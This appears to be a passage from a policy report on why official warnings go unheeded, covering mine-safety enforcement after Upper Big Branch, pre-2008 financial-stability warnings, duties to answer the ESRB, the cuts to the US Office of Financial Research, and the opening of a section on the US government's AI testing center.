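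None of these explanations fully accounts for four trips past missing roof supports. An inexperienced inspector might not have noticed them, but one who knew the rule might have stopped expecting a citation to change anything. The Independent Panel read 28 of the internal reviewers' interviews and found that the reviewers had mainly asked whether staff knew the rules, and had seldom asked why someone who knew a rule had not applied it. The interviews therefore do not rule out a mild form of capture, in which inspectors grow used to the conditions they see every day.

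### What the 2013 rule changed

MSHA used the pattern sanction without waiting for new rules. In April 2011 it issued notices to two coal operations, the first to face the sanction's full effect since Congress created it in 1977. This suggests that much of the earlier problem was a lack of will and organisation.

The new rule took effect on 25 March 2013. MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013) explains that the rule removed both limits MSHA had imposed on itself in 1990. MSHA can now count citations as soon as inspectors issue them, without waiting for appeals, and it no longer has to send a warning letter first. It must still review every mine at least once a year. It publishes the numerical criteria, and owners can check each month on its website whether their mine meets them.

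Mine owners objected that MSHA could now impose one of its toughest penalties based on citations that a judge might later overturn. They also pointed to the warning letters' 94% success rate. MSHA answered that some owners improved just enough to get off the list, and that 13 of the 62 mines that received letters had deteriorated enough within about two years to qualify for a second one. It promised that owners could meet the district manager to correct errors in the data, submit an improvement plan and ask for quick temporary relief from a closure order.

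Both sides had a point. Warning letters required few resources and usually worked for a few months. The new rule reaches persistent offenders sooner but is more likely to punish a mine for violations that are not upheld. Both approaches depend on inspectors finding violations and judging their seriousness correctly, which they often failed to do at Upper Big Branch. The new rule did not give inspectors more time or experience.

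MSHA put Brody Mining's No. 1 mine on notice in October 2013, and the company contested the orders that followed. When the case reached the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission in 2014, the commissioners observed that MSHA had "only recently" begun to use the sanction.

After the disaster, MSHA also raised the required share of non-combustible material in mine dust to 80% throughout a mine, split the overloaded district in two and began surprise inspections by experienced teams, completing 387 by the end of 2011. The internal review had made 100 recommendations. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General tested 38 of those that MSHA had reported as complete and concluded in *MSHA Is Making Progress to Implement the Upper Big Branch Internal Review* (2013) that the agency was generally making progress. Reviews after earlier disasters had also led to improvements, so a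 better test of these changes is whether the next internal review finds the same faults.

### The research after the Bureau

ETHW's *U.S. Bureau of Mines* records that Congress voted to close the Bureau in 1995. In 1996 many of its safety researchers and much of its equipment and money went to NIOSH, which preserved most of the warning function. By 2011 NIOSH had about 350 engineers, scientists and technicians working on mine safety. NIOSH was not responsible for promoting the mining industry, so the move removed the last of the Bureau's old conflict of interest.

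Like the Bureau, NIOSH could not make anyone use its discoveries, and the dust meter shows the consequences. To check whether a mine had spread enough rock dust, inspectors had to mail samples to a laboratory and wait up to three weeks for the results, by which time the miners had moved on. In 1986 government researchers applied for a patent on a portable meter that could give the answer underground. The Bureau reported in 1989 that it was preparing the meter for sale. NIOSH said the same in 1997 and again in 2006, when the meter won an award, but in April 2010 no US mine was using one.

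The delay began years before the Bureau closed and continued afterwards, so the closure did not cause it. The researchers needed a manufacturer, which would need customers, and MSHA could have created them by ordering mines to test their dust on every shift. The law allowed MSHA to force mines to adopt new technology, as McAteer and his colleagues note, but it never did so. The 1977 reformers had good reason to take enforcement away from a department that promoted mining, but nobody gave MSHA a duty to act on the researchers' findings or explain why it would not.

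On 15 March 2010 an inspector took 14 dust samples at Upper Big Branch, and they reached the laboratory the next day. The laboratory was helping NIOSH evaluate the meter, and staff tested the samples with it on 31 March. They did not finish the official tests until 7 April, two days after the explosion. Six samples were too wet to test and only one of the other eight failed, so a quick result might not have alarmed anyone. But the meter had been ready for years, and with it the inspector could have tested many more places and had the results before leaving the mine.

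On 1 April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, NIOSH's parent, sent layoff notices to most of the institute's staff, including mining researchers in Pittsburgh and Spokane whose work descended from the Bureau's. The institute still existed in law, but it lost capacity unusually suddenly.

A coal miner sued, and on 13 May a federal judge in West Virginia ordered the department to restore the division that screens miners for black lung. The order did not cover explosion research. The department brought back about 300 people that spring, mostly in the screening division and the institute's Cincinnati offices. In January 2026 it withdrew its remaining layoff notices at NIOSH.

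The mining programme's future was therefore uncertain for nine months, long enough for researchers to retire or take other jobs. It may not be able to replace those who left. In 2012 the Independent Panel had already warned that mining faculty, engineers and NIOSH's own mining researchers were retiring in large numbers, and that too few qualified people were coming forward to replace them.

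## Financial-stability warnings before 2008 and the duty to answer created afterwards

NIOSH could not make anyone act on its findings about mine dust, and the institutions that watched banks before 2008 had much the same difficulty. Several of them described parts of the coming crisis in print. In mid-2007, defaults on American subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit histories) began to bring down lenders and investment funds. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, credit became scarce around the world. Governments then created new monitors and, in some cases, required officials to reply to them.

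### What the Bank of England told its readers

The Bank of England published a Financial Stability Report twice a year. In July 2006 its staff reorganised the report around a small number of weaknesses, as they explained in *A new approach to assessing risks to financial stability*. The *Financial Stability Report* (2006) covered six. Two were central to the crisis that followed: investors were accepting unusually low returns for taking risks, and the largest international banks were becoming more important to the whole system. The other four were corporate debt, household debt, imbalances between the major economies, and dependence on shared payment and settlement systems.

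The staff thought "far and away the most likely outcome in the near term" was that none of the six would cause serious trouble. They thought that in an extreme case, losses from some of them could come close to a year's profits for the major British banks, an amount the system could absorb. They acknowledged that their method measured loan losses better than liquidity risk, the danger that a bank cannot raise cash when it needs it.

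The next report, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2007), went to the printers on 23 April. It gave a good account of the problems in the subprime market. Lenders who sold their loans on had less reason to check borrowers, investors relied too heavily on credit ratings, and banks could be left holding loans they had meant to sell if buyers disappeared. The staff warned that similar trouble in a bigger market could be more serious, but their summary began by calling the UK financial system "highly resilient". They noticed that banks were borrowing more from financial markets, but thought the banks' use of riskier short-term market borrowing was more modest. Less than five months later Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied heavily on market funding, needed emergency cash from the Bank. The government took it over in February 2008.

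The 2007 report was meant for financial firms, foreign authorities and the wider public, so no particular official had to decide anything after reading it. Its main recommendations were better stress tests, sturdier payment systems and better crisis planning, none of which required a bank to lend less or hold more capital. The Bank could not order such changes because a separate regulator supervised individual banks.

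That October, the Bank of England (2007) reported that its market contacts had shared its view that investors were being paid too little for taking risks, but had feared losing market share if they held back. Persuading firms one at a time could not solve this problem. Someone had to be able to restrain them all at once. The Bank had also underestimated the danger. John Gieve, its deputy governor, admitted that neither firms nor authorities had anticipated the "speed and ferocity" of the disruption, according to *Repricing of risk tests resilience of financial system, Bank of England says* (Langton, 2007).

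### William White's long warning

William White was more worried and had better access to the people who could act. From 1995 to 2008 he was economic adviser at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks in Basel, where he led the preparation of the annual report, according to FONDAD's *William (Bill) White*. In *Mercedes Cardona Intreview* (2026), White recalls that the BIS had focused on the dangers of excessive debt since the early 1990s. Its economists wrote public reports as well as internal papers for the central bankers who met there, including US Federal Reserve officials.

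In 2003 White and his colleague Claudio Borio presented a paper at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. They argued that central banks should take rapid growth in credit and asset prices into account when setting interest rates. The economics blog Macro Market Musings (2009) quotes the German magazine Der Spiegel's account of how White's team saw the American property bubble developing. But central bankers preferred the views of Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve until 2006, according to *The Man Nobody Wanted to Hear* (Balzli and Schiessl, 2009).

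White's warning therefore reached the right people, and they understood it. Acting on it would have been expensive because it meant raising interest rates while inflation was low to prevent a crisis that might never come. The warning also had no date. The BIS had worried about debt for more than a decade, and a central banker who accepted White's theory in 2003 had no obvious way to tell whether the danger was one year away or ten. In March 2008, *Past financial crises, the current financial turmoil* (White, 2008) again traced the trouble to very rapid credit growth and cautioned against focusing only on new financial products. White deserves credit for consistently identifying the cause, but he did not predict when the crisis would come.

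### The IMF's study of its own failure

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and the economies of its member countries, work that it calls surveillance. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examined what the IMF had told its members between 2004 and 2007. A team led by Ruben Lamdany and Nancy Wagner carried out the evaluation for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which is independent of the IMF's managers. The team studied 40 economies, including the European Union as a whole. It read internal and public documents, interviewed staff, board members and national officials, and held focus groups and workshops. It asked whether the IMF had noticed the growing weaknesses and said so clearly, but did not expect it to have predicted the crisis.

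The team checked each kind of evidence against the others and discarded unusual opinions unless something else supported them. This guards against one person's grievance, but it also favours explanations that many staff already shared. The outside advisers were not entirely detached, since they included White, whom national officials often named as someone they had failed to heed, and Rachel Lomax, who had sat on the board responsible for the Bank of England's reports.

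The IMF had mostly been reassuring. In April 2007 it predicted continued strong growth in its main economic report and said the risks had declined since the previous September. Its separate report on financial stability described many of the dangers, but only in general terms and under cheerful headlines. Nearly half of the IMF's country economists who answered a survey said they seldom or never used the stability report. The IMF had also praised the light regulation of banks in the United States and Britain and recommended it to other rich countries.

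Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, told the Jackson Hole conference in August 2005 that new financial products might be making the world riskier. He described how a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. The IMF posted his speech on its website, but nobody followed up his analysis, and it did not influence its main reports.

The evaluators attributed much of this to groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to leave its basic assumptions unchallenged. Most of the staff were macroeconomists, who study whole economies. They believed that markets would discipline large banks and that a major crisis in a rich country was unlikely. A majority of the staff who reviewed the 2006 financial stability report, along with managers and many board members, doubted its conclusion that financial innovation was making banks more resilient, but the IMF's message changed little.

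The IMF's deference to its large members made the problem worse. The United States refused repeated requests for a full IMF assessment of its financial system. In 2001 the IMF began an exercise to identify countries at risk of a crisis, but it covered only emerging economies. Some senior staff explained that it would have been uncomfortable to tell the governments of rich countries that they were on the list. In 2009 staff applied a new version to rich countries, using data available in 2006, and it flagged the United States, Britain and Iceland. They had designed that version with hindsight, so the result shows only that the 2006 data contained useful warning signs.

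Staff were also afraid to dissent. Several senior staff members said strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Others thought managers would side with a government in any dispute, and one said of the largest shareholders that "you're owned by these governments". Officials in some large rich countries, though not the United States, had openly pressed the IMF to change its conclusions, and a staff member described the final meetings with one government as "really just negotiation sessions on language". Governments rarely asked the IMF to replace members of a visiting team, but people throughout the organisation knew that it happened.

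The evaluators concluded that political pressure had not been a major cause of the failure, with the possible exception of self-censorship. But they described the staff's awe of national experts as perhaps a case of "intellectual capture", which is a fair description. The doubts about the 2006 report also show that what the IMF published differed from what insiders thought, although nobody showed that a government's complaint had caused the difference. The evidence of capture is stronger here than at MSHA, where inspectors kept issuing citations to the company they were supposed to restrain.

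IMF staff accepted the main finding but objected to parts of the explanation. They called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation" and pointed out that most financial experts outside the IMF had missed the crisis too. They also said they had lacked data on the risks that banks kept off their balance sheets. The evaluators had already answered this last point by noting that the IMF had praised those financial systems despite the missing data.

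The staff's better argument was that emphasising risks more often, as the evaluators advised, could lead to routine recitals of risk and more false alarms, which would weaken the IMF's influence. Some governments already complained that the IMF gave them a "laundry list of warnings" with no priorities. Others admitted they could not remember warnings the IMF had given them privately, because nobody had written them down.

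### Two bodies with a claim to a reply

A group of experts led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the IMF, recommended a European body to watch the whole financial system, and the European Commission (2009) proposed a law to create it. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) began in December 2010, the same year the United States created a new financial monitor. The president of the European Central Bank chairs the ESRB. National central bank governors, or equivalent officials, hold 27 of the 37 votes on its General Board, which makes the main decisions. General Board members may not work in the financial industry, and since a 2019 amendment they may not hold posts in national governments.

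*Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which established the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), requires those who receive its recommendations to act or explain why they have not. This duty is often said to cover the ESRB's warnings too, but it does not. A warning identifies a significant risk, and the General Board can adopt one by a simple majority. A recommendation also asks for specific action by a deadline and needs two-thirds of the votes cast. Whoever receives it must tell the ESRB, the European Parliament, the Council of national ministers and the Commission what they have done, and justify any inaction. The ESRB cannot impose fines, but if it finds the justification inadequate, it informs the Parliament and the Council. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament may then invite the ESRB's chair to explain that finding.

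Britain went further with the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which gained its legal powers in April 2013 under the Financial Services Act 2012. The committee now prepares the Financial Stability Report. It can make recommendations to anyone, but only the two main financial regulators must comply or explain why they haven't. It can also give those regulators orders, called directions, on subjects that ministers choose with Parliament's approval. These subjects include how much people may borrow relative to their income or the value of their home, and how much capital banks must hold against property loans.

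| Instrument | Recipient | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| ESRB warning | Governments, regulators or EU bodies | Nothing, but may publish a response |
| ESRB recommendation | Governments, regulators or EU bodies | Report action or justify inaction |
| Financial Policy Committee recommendation | The two main regulators | Comply or explain |
| Financial Policy Committee recommendation | Anyone else | Nothing |
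| Financial Policy Committee direction | The two main regulators | Obey |

The British arrangement can work quickly. In June 2014 the committee recommended that no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages should be for 4.5 times the borrower's income or more. The regulators put the limit into effect that October. But the heads of both regulators sit on the committee, so they had helped shape the recommendation they carried out. The committee still issues general warnings. In July 2026 it reported that weaknesses in government debt markets and private credit remained, and that some of the weaknesses it watches had become more pronounced since December, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE's Financial Policy Committee publishes July 2026 financial stability report* (2026).

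### The housing warnings of 2016

The ESRB's first public warnings came nearly six years after its founding. Its staff had compared housing markets across the EU and then studied some of them in depth. The ESRB's *Vulnerabilities in the EU residential real estate sector* (2016) examines property values, household finances and banks for signs of strain. On 22 September 2016 the General Board adopted warnings to Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain.

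The concerns differed by country. Finland's problem was high and rising household debt, much of it owed by a small group of households, and the ESRB saw no significant overvaluation of homes there, according to FIN-FSA's *Warning issued by the European Systemic Risk Board to Finland*. The ESRB addressed each warning to the relevant minister and published all eight on 28 November. Dierick lists the governments' responses as part of the published record, so the ministers did answer, although the law did not require them to reply, promise any action or set a date.

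Three years later the ESRB decided that this had not been enough in most of the eight countries. On 27 June 2019 it adopted recommendations to six of them, all but Austria and Britain. It also sent warnings to five other countries: the Czech Republic, Germany, France, Iceland and Norway. *EU watchdog sounds alarm bell on housing market in 11 countries* (Canepa, 2019) described a warning as an earlier stage of intervention. The ESRB published the recommendations and warnings in September 2019.

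Luxembourg shows what happened between the two stages. Its regulators had no legal power to limit mortgages according to the borrower's income or the value of the home. By September 2019 the government had proposed a law to give them that power, but parliament had not passed it, according to the local magazine Delano. The ESRB recommended that Luxembourg adopt the law, use the new power and make structural changes to its mortgage and housing markets. Parliament passed the law in December 2019, and the first limits took effect on 1 January 2021, more than four years after the original warning. House prices had risen quickly throughout that period. The new limits still allowed first-time buyers to borrow the full price of a home.

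### Action or polite replies

Luxembourg is the best evidence here that a duty to answer can change policy. Parliament had not passed the law in the three years after a warning, but passed it about five months after a recommendation. However, the government had proposed the law before it had any duty to explain itself, so parliament might have passed it anyway. The recommendation probably made further delay more embarrassing, but it did not make the eventual limits strict.

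Six countries needed a second, stronger message, which suggests that voluntary replies had achieved too little, but this evidence is also imperfect. Mario Draghi, who chaired the ESRB in 2016, told the European Parliament that household debt and overvalued housing develop over years, according to Delano's *Lux warned over vulnerable property market*. They can take just as long to shrink, so a government that acted promptly in 2016 might still have had a risky housing market in 2019. Britain, which had a committee with real power over mortgages, did not receive a recommendation, but neither did Austria.

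The IMF's history shows that an institution can respond politely to criticism without fixing the faults. Its board discussed the evaluation in January 2011 and broadly endorsed the recommendations. But several directors rejected one of the most concrete, a unit that would study extreme risks and report directly to senior managers, because they thought it would overlap with newer projects. The evaluation also listed earlier reviews that had found the same faults. In 1995, a report on the IMF's monitoring of Mexico said that the organisation's culture discouraged frank discussion of risks. In 1999, outside experts urged managers to support staff who gave frank advice, much as the evaluation later did.

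A duty to answer may also weaken the warning itself. Central bank governors hold most of the votes on the ESRB's General Board, and their own banks may have to carry out its recommendations. This gives them a reason to prefer requests that are easy to meet, and the two-thirds rule lets a minority of them block a demanding one. Outsiders who count how many recommendations governments followed will miss any stronger versions that the board never adopted. IMF staff faced a similar temptation when they negotiated the wording of their conclusions with governments.

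Denmark's Systemic Risk Council deals with part of this problem by separating its views from the government's. When it addresses an "observation", its mildest kind of statement, to the government, it must include a statement from the ministries' representatives. Readers can see any disagreement immediately, although an observation creates no duty to act.

On this evidence, a duty to answer works best when the request is specific and has a deadline, and the recipient already has the power to carry it out. The British mortgage limit fits that description much better than the Bank of England's April 2007 report does. A duty to reply to that report would have achieved little, because the Bank had not asked anyone in particular to do anything costly.

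## The US Office of Financial Research, 2010–2026

During the 2008 crisis, American officials discovered how little they knew about the financial system, especially the parts outside traditional banks. Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which created two bodies to watch the system as a whole. The Treasury secretary chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council (the Council), which brings together the heads of the federal financial regulators. The Office of Financial Research (OFR), a unit inside the Treasury, collects data and studies risks for the Council.

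Opponents in Congress tried five times to abolish the office or cut most of its funding, and failed each time. The Treasury then halved the office's staff in 2025 without any new law, and in 2026 set out to reduce it to about 70 people.

### What the Dodd-Frank Act built

Under the U.S. Code, the president appoints the office's director, with the Senate's consent, for six years. The director must testify to two congressional committees each year about emerging threats, and no other official may require a review of that testimony first. The National Intelligence Officer for Warning never had such a guarantee. The guarantee does not cover the written report on threats that the office must also send to Congress every year.

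The office can require reports from any financial company to judge whether the company, or a market it trades in, threatens the country's financial stability. It must first coordinate with the company's main regulator and use existing information where it can. If a company refuses, the director can issue a subpoena enforceable in court. The law also requires the Treasury to bar staff who have seen confidential company data from working for a financial company for a year afterward, which offers some protection against capture by the industry.

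Congress set up the office to be funded without yearly appropriations votes. The Federal Reserve paid for its first two years. Since then its money has come from fees on the largest banks, now those with at least $250 billion in assets, and on any other firms that the Federal Reserve supervises. The fees must equal the office's total expenses.

Staff had much weaker protection. The director sets the budget and "may fix the number of" employees, in consultation with the Council's chair, and the law sets no minimum for either. The law also does not require the Council to respond to the office's findings, whereas recipients of a European Systemic Risk Board recommendation must respond.

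### The market nobody could see

The office's clearest achievement concerns repurchase agreements, or repos, which are short-term loans, often overnight, in which the borrower hands over securities as collateral. Lehman Brothers lost most of the cash it had raised through repos as its mortgage losses became apparent.

In February 2019 the office adopted a rule to collect data on repos that pass through a clearing house, which guarantees both sides of the deal. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* lists this data among the office's significant accomplishments. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses it to help calculate SOFR, the interest-rate benchmark that replaced the discredited LIBOR.

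Regulators still could not see the largest part of the market, because it consists of loans that two firms arrange directly, without a clearing house. Securities dealers with at least $10 billion of these loans began reporting them daily to the office in December 2024, and other large firms followed in July 2025. The loans totalled about $5 trillion a day, in addition to the $7 trillion that regulators could already see. The Office of Financial Research's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) describes the new data as helpful in analysing the market volatility of April 2025.

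The Office got these reports more than 14 years after the Dodd-Frank Act, a long delay for a market that had helped cause Lehman's collapse. The 2018 staff cuts probably slowed the work. But no other agency had collected the data.

The office's record of warnings is less impressive. From 2015 to 2019, the headlines in the Office of Financial Research's *Press Releases* nearly always put the risks to American finance at "moderate" or in the "medium" range. The December 2019 assessment was also "moderate", three months before the pandemic threw markets into turmoil. An overall grade that stays in the middle for five years gives officials little reason to act, much as the weekly Watch Report did, even though nobody would expect financial analysts to forecast a virus. The office acknowledged in 2020 that the turbulence had exposed limits in conventional market monitoring. It reported elevated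 threats that year and again in January and December 2023.

### The case against the office, and the reply

In 2013 the Council was reviewing which companies outside banking were risky enough to designate for Federal Reserve supervision, and it asked the office to study asset managers, firms that invest other people's money. The study, delivered that September, identified activities in the industry that could create, amplify or spread financial stress. Designated companies must also help fund the office through fees. Another designation would not have brought the office more money, because the fees only cover its expenses, but any firm that might be designated had a strong interest in disputing the analysis.

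Critics also accused the office of exceeding its authority when it gathered data from financial firms, and of exposing that data to privacy and cyber risks. Kutler (2026) points out in *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* that the Dodd-Frank Act gave the office explicit authority to collect data and that it never had a data breach. The office must also go through a company's regulator first, which limits how intrusive it can be.

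Opponents in Congress have mainly argued that the office duplicates other agencies' work. Senators Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, and Ted Cruz have both taken this position. House Republicans said the Council could do its own research. The argument has some merit. The Federal Reserve publishes two reports a year on financial stability, and the IMF publishes its own. The Securities and Exchange Commission set up an Office of Risk Assessment in 2014, partly to support its work with the Council.

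In June 2025 more than 50 former officials and academics wrote to Congress to defend the office. They included Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, who had both chaired the Federal Reserve, and Richard Berner, the office's first director. The signatories argued that its data and research had helped both regulators and the public, and that crises are costly and recovery is slow. An employee told Government Executive, a magazine for federal managers, that the office supports other agencies' work without duplicating it.

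The repo data shows that the office's data collection does not duplicate other agencies' work. The complaint of duplication is fairer when applied to the annual survey of risks, because it is much harder to show that the office catches dangers other agencies miss than to point to a gap in the data.

Cruz also complained that nobody oversees the fees. Congress deliberately gave up its usual control over the office's spending, and the companies that pay the fees have no vote on it either. That may be a reasonable way to protect the office's independence, but it makes the office independent only of Congress.

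### Five failed bills and one round of cuts

In 2017 the House passed a broad bill that would have eliminated the office, but the Senate did not pass it. Cruz introduced bills to abolish the office in 2019, 2021 and 2023, but all failed. In 2025 the House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending law, would have effectively closed the office by cutting its budget. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not qualify for the special budget procedure Republicans were using to pass the act.

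The first serious damage to the office came from inside the Treasury. Berner left in 2017, before his six-year term ended, and Kenneth Phelan, the Treasury's chief risk officer, became acting director while keeping his other job. The office went from 210 staff to 152 during fiscal 2018, which began in October 2017, and cut another 40 positions shortly afterwards. Its budget fell from a peak of $94.9 million in 2016 to $75.9 million in 2018.

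Phelan also said the office had refocused on serving the Council and its member agencies. The law gives it that purpose, but also requires it to report to Congress on threats. The office may have caused some of its own difficulties. In November 2017 it published a study it had commissioned on how to improve its workplace culture.

Staffing recovered under President Biden, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. The figures are in full-time equivalents, which average the hours worked over the year.

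| Fiscal year | Staff | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 111 | 70.5 |
| 2022 | 119 | 76.7 |
| 2023 | 134 | 98.9 |
| 2024 | 162 | 119.1 |
| 2025 | 189 | 100.5 |
| 2026 (planned) | 72 | 85.5 |
| 2027 (planned) | 72 | 62.0 |

The spending column understates the 2026 drop because about $23.5 million of that year's budget pays for the downsizing, including severance. The 2027 figure, just over half of what the office spent in 2024, is a better guide to what the smaller office will cost.

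### The run-down of 2025 and 2026

The office had 205 employees in January 2025, when Trump returned to the White House. Within weeks, staff were invited to two-hour sessions on the layoff process, according to internal documents described in American Banker's *Pink slips coming for big chunk of Dodd-Frank agency staff*. Lawsuits repeatedly delayed compulsory layoffs, but 30 per cent of the staff accepted offers of several months' paid leave followed by resignation, and others left on their own. By the end of September, 109 employees remained.

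The Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification FY 2026* had already set the target at 70 staff of its own, plus two lawyers from elsewhere in the Treasury. It also cut the plan for fiscal 2025 from 231 staff and $124.6 million to 196 staff and $110.7 million, and actual spending was lower still.

On 2 March 2026 the Treasury formally told staff that it would abolish a significant number of positions. Lincoln Foran, who had recently joined and was serving as director, addressed the workforce for the first time at a meeting he called with an hour's notice. He told them he understood how they felt because his father had worked at Bear Stearns, an investment bank that failed in 2008. Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) reports that the office had about 100 staff by then. The layoffs were to take effect by 15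 May, according to CFO Brew's *Treasury plans staff cuts at office that analyzes financial system risks* (2026).

There appears to be no public count of how many staff remained after that date. As of late June 2026, the office had issued no press releases since publishing its annual report the previous November, compared with nine in 2023. Press releases are a poor measure of research, and the office's website was still featuring research briefs in April, including one on private credit. But outsiders have little other evidence of whether the office can still do its job.

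The Treasury's planned cuts do not match the complaint about duplication. If it had mainly wanted to remove overlap, it would have protected the data staff and cut researchers. Instead, the Data Center falls from 29 staff in 2025 to 10 in 2026, while the Research and Analysis Center falls from 40 to 24. The data work may survive better than the staffing cut would imply, because the Data Center's spending drops by only about a fifth by 2027 and shared Treasury services can partly replace the technology staff who support it. But ten people will have to check and maintain daily reports on trillions of dollars in loans.

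Saving public money does not explain the cuts either. Fees on large financial companies pay for the office, so shrinking it does not reduce the deficit. Those fees were due to fall from $94.2 million in 2025 to $52.0 million in 2027. A saving of $42 million a year, shared among the country's largest banks, is too small to be a likely motive, though Senator Elizabeth Warren called the cuts a giveaway to Wall Street.

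An employee gave Government Executive a darker explanation, that the administration did not want anyone pointing out the risks. The Treasury did not comment. The administration was cutting staff across the government, but by March 2026 most agencies seemed to have shelved their layoff plans, while this office was resuming its own. That suggests somebody specifically wanted the office smaller, but it doesn't show that the aim was to suppress warnings. Years of Republican opposition to the office on other grounds would be enough to explain the cuts.

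### What a smaller office stops doing

In July 2023 the office launched the Joint Analysis Data Environment, a shared platform on which all the Council's agencies could study the same data. James Martin, then the acting director, said that "risks travel from one regulated space to another." The office shut the platform down in 2025, citing limited resources in an annual report. It also ended research partnerships and bought less data. Each regulator can still study its own firms, but the platform was meant to detect risks that cross regulatory boundaries.

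The office's official performance measures did not reflect any of this. They include how promptly it answers the Council's research requests and how many of its public monitoring tools are up to date. In fiscal 2025 the office lost 47% of its workforce, yet it answered every request on time, updated 99% of the tools and reported exceeding its targets. None of the measures covers whether the office noticed a new danger or told anyone about it, so an office could meet them all while doing only routine upkeep.

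The tone of its reports also changed. The 2025 annual report states that "nothing in this report necessarily implies a need for regulation", that financial markets often discipline themselves, and that obvious risks are generally self-limiting. The IMF's evaluators had listed a similar faith in market discipline among the reasons its staff missed the 2008 crisis. The belief is not always wrong, and the report does disclose that hedge funds' borrowing is close to a record high, but it reassures readers that markets are getting better at coping when the funds suddenly have to cut back.

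This could be the staff's honest opinion, but it also fits the views of the Council's chair, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told Congress in February 2026 that the administration was moving away from "regulation by reflex". No draft that managers softened has come to light, but current and former employees told Government Executive that the administration had worked to limit what the office publishes. People who expect to lose their jobs also have a reason to write cautiously, even without an order.

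### Why the law saved the office but not its staff

Only Congress can abolish the office or close either of the two centres named in the law. The Treasury's plan keeps the office and shrinks the two centres, which it retains "as required by statute". The 2026 budget described cuts to data purchases, partnerships and contractors that would leave enough to meet the minimum statutory requirements. That minimum is very low because the law lists duties but doesn't say how many people should carry them out.

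Fee funding protected the office from the congressional committees that decide most agencies' budgets, but not from the Treasury secretary, whom the director must consult on budget and staffing. Because the fees only match expenses, cutting expenses also cuts the fees, and the office never builds up income that someone would have to take away. Managers told staff that the layoffs were necessary because the Treasury had decided to shrink the 2026 budget. The large companies that pay the fees had no obvious reason to object to the cuts.

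A determined director could have resisted, but the office usually had none. The Senate confirmed Berner in January 2013 and his successor, Dino Falaschetti, in June 2019. Falaschetti left in 2022. Biden's nominee failed to win confirmation, and the office still had no confirmed director in April 2026. Both rounds of deep cuts happened while the post was vacant, as did most of the growth between them, which suggests that a vacancy leaves the size of the office to whichever administration is in power. Even a confirmed director has limited security, because the section of the law that creates the six-year term does not restrict the president's power to remove the director early.

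The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the same act created, fared better in court. The administration tried to dismiss nearly two-thirds of its staff, about the same share as at the OFR. A judge blocked this in March 2025, and an appeals court upheld the order in June 2026 (Berry 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). In July, under an agreement between the bureau and its union, another order put the layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). A similar rule would have suited the OFR well, since nearly half its staff had left by the time its layoffs could legally proceed.

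### Minimum staffing as a remedy

In January 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, proposed to close the gaps in the 2010 law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Enhancing Financial Stability Research and Oversight Act* (2026) would require the director to employ at least 231 staff, rather than letting the director choose the number. The budget could not fall below $124.627 million, a figure that would rise each year with the wages of state and local government workers. The director would no longer have to consult the Treasury secretary on staffing or the budget, and the bill would give the secretary no authority to influence them. The Council would have its own minimum of 48 staff.

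The staffing and budget floors for the office are exactly the levels it had planned for fiscal 2025 before Trump's return. It never reached either level, and its staff recently peaked at 205, so the floors are easy to attack as wasteful. The staffing floor would also require the office to more than triple the workforce it now plans, and experienced analysts who left in 2025 may not want to come back.

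A staffing floor would still have changed what happened in 2025. The director would have been legally required to replace staff who resigned, and a budget built around 72 people would have been clearly unlawful. A court could also check a headcount much more easily than it could judge whether a small staff was adequately "monitoring" the financial system. But the bill does not say who could bring the case.

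The bill also would not make the president nominate a director. It would give the director sole control of the budget, even if that director thought the office should do little. Such a director could fill 231 posts with people who maintain databases and never warn anyone. The bill explicitly keeps the fees away from the appropriations committees, which would add weight to Cruz's complaint about oversight. Requiring the Council to publish a reply to each threat the office identifies would strengthen the office's warnings more than the bill would, but it would not help keep the staff who write them.

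The proposal looks unlikely to pass. Foster first introduced it in December 2019 and reintroduced it in May 2022, and it died in committee both times. He tried again in July 2024 with Joyce Beatty and Brad Sherman (Rep. Joyce Beatty's office, *Beatty Joins Reps. Foster, Sherman in Introducing Legislation*, 2024). All five sponsors of the 2026 version are Democrats, and Republicans control the House.

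Foster had more success in February 2026, when the House passed his bipartisan bill on the Council's procedures. The bill would require the Council to work with a company and its regulator to reduce the danger before designating the whole company as a threat to the financial system (Rep. Bill Foster's office, *Rep. Foster's Bipartisan FSOC Improvement Act Passes House*, 2026). Foster argues that this would make the Council more responsive, because designation is slow and expensive. It might also give a company more time to contest the evidence, much of which comes from an office that now has fewer people to defend it.

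## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2023–2026

The Treasury could shrink the Office of Financial Research but not close it, because Congress had created it by law. No law requires the main US office that tests frontier AI to exist. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In 2026 the White House removed the center's new director after four days, assigned testing of models' cyberattack skills to other agencies, and reportedly told the center to stop publishing its results.

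### An office without a law

The Biden administration put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, so the institute could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. Because all the institute's authority came from the executive branch, a later president could redirect it without asking Congress.

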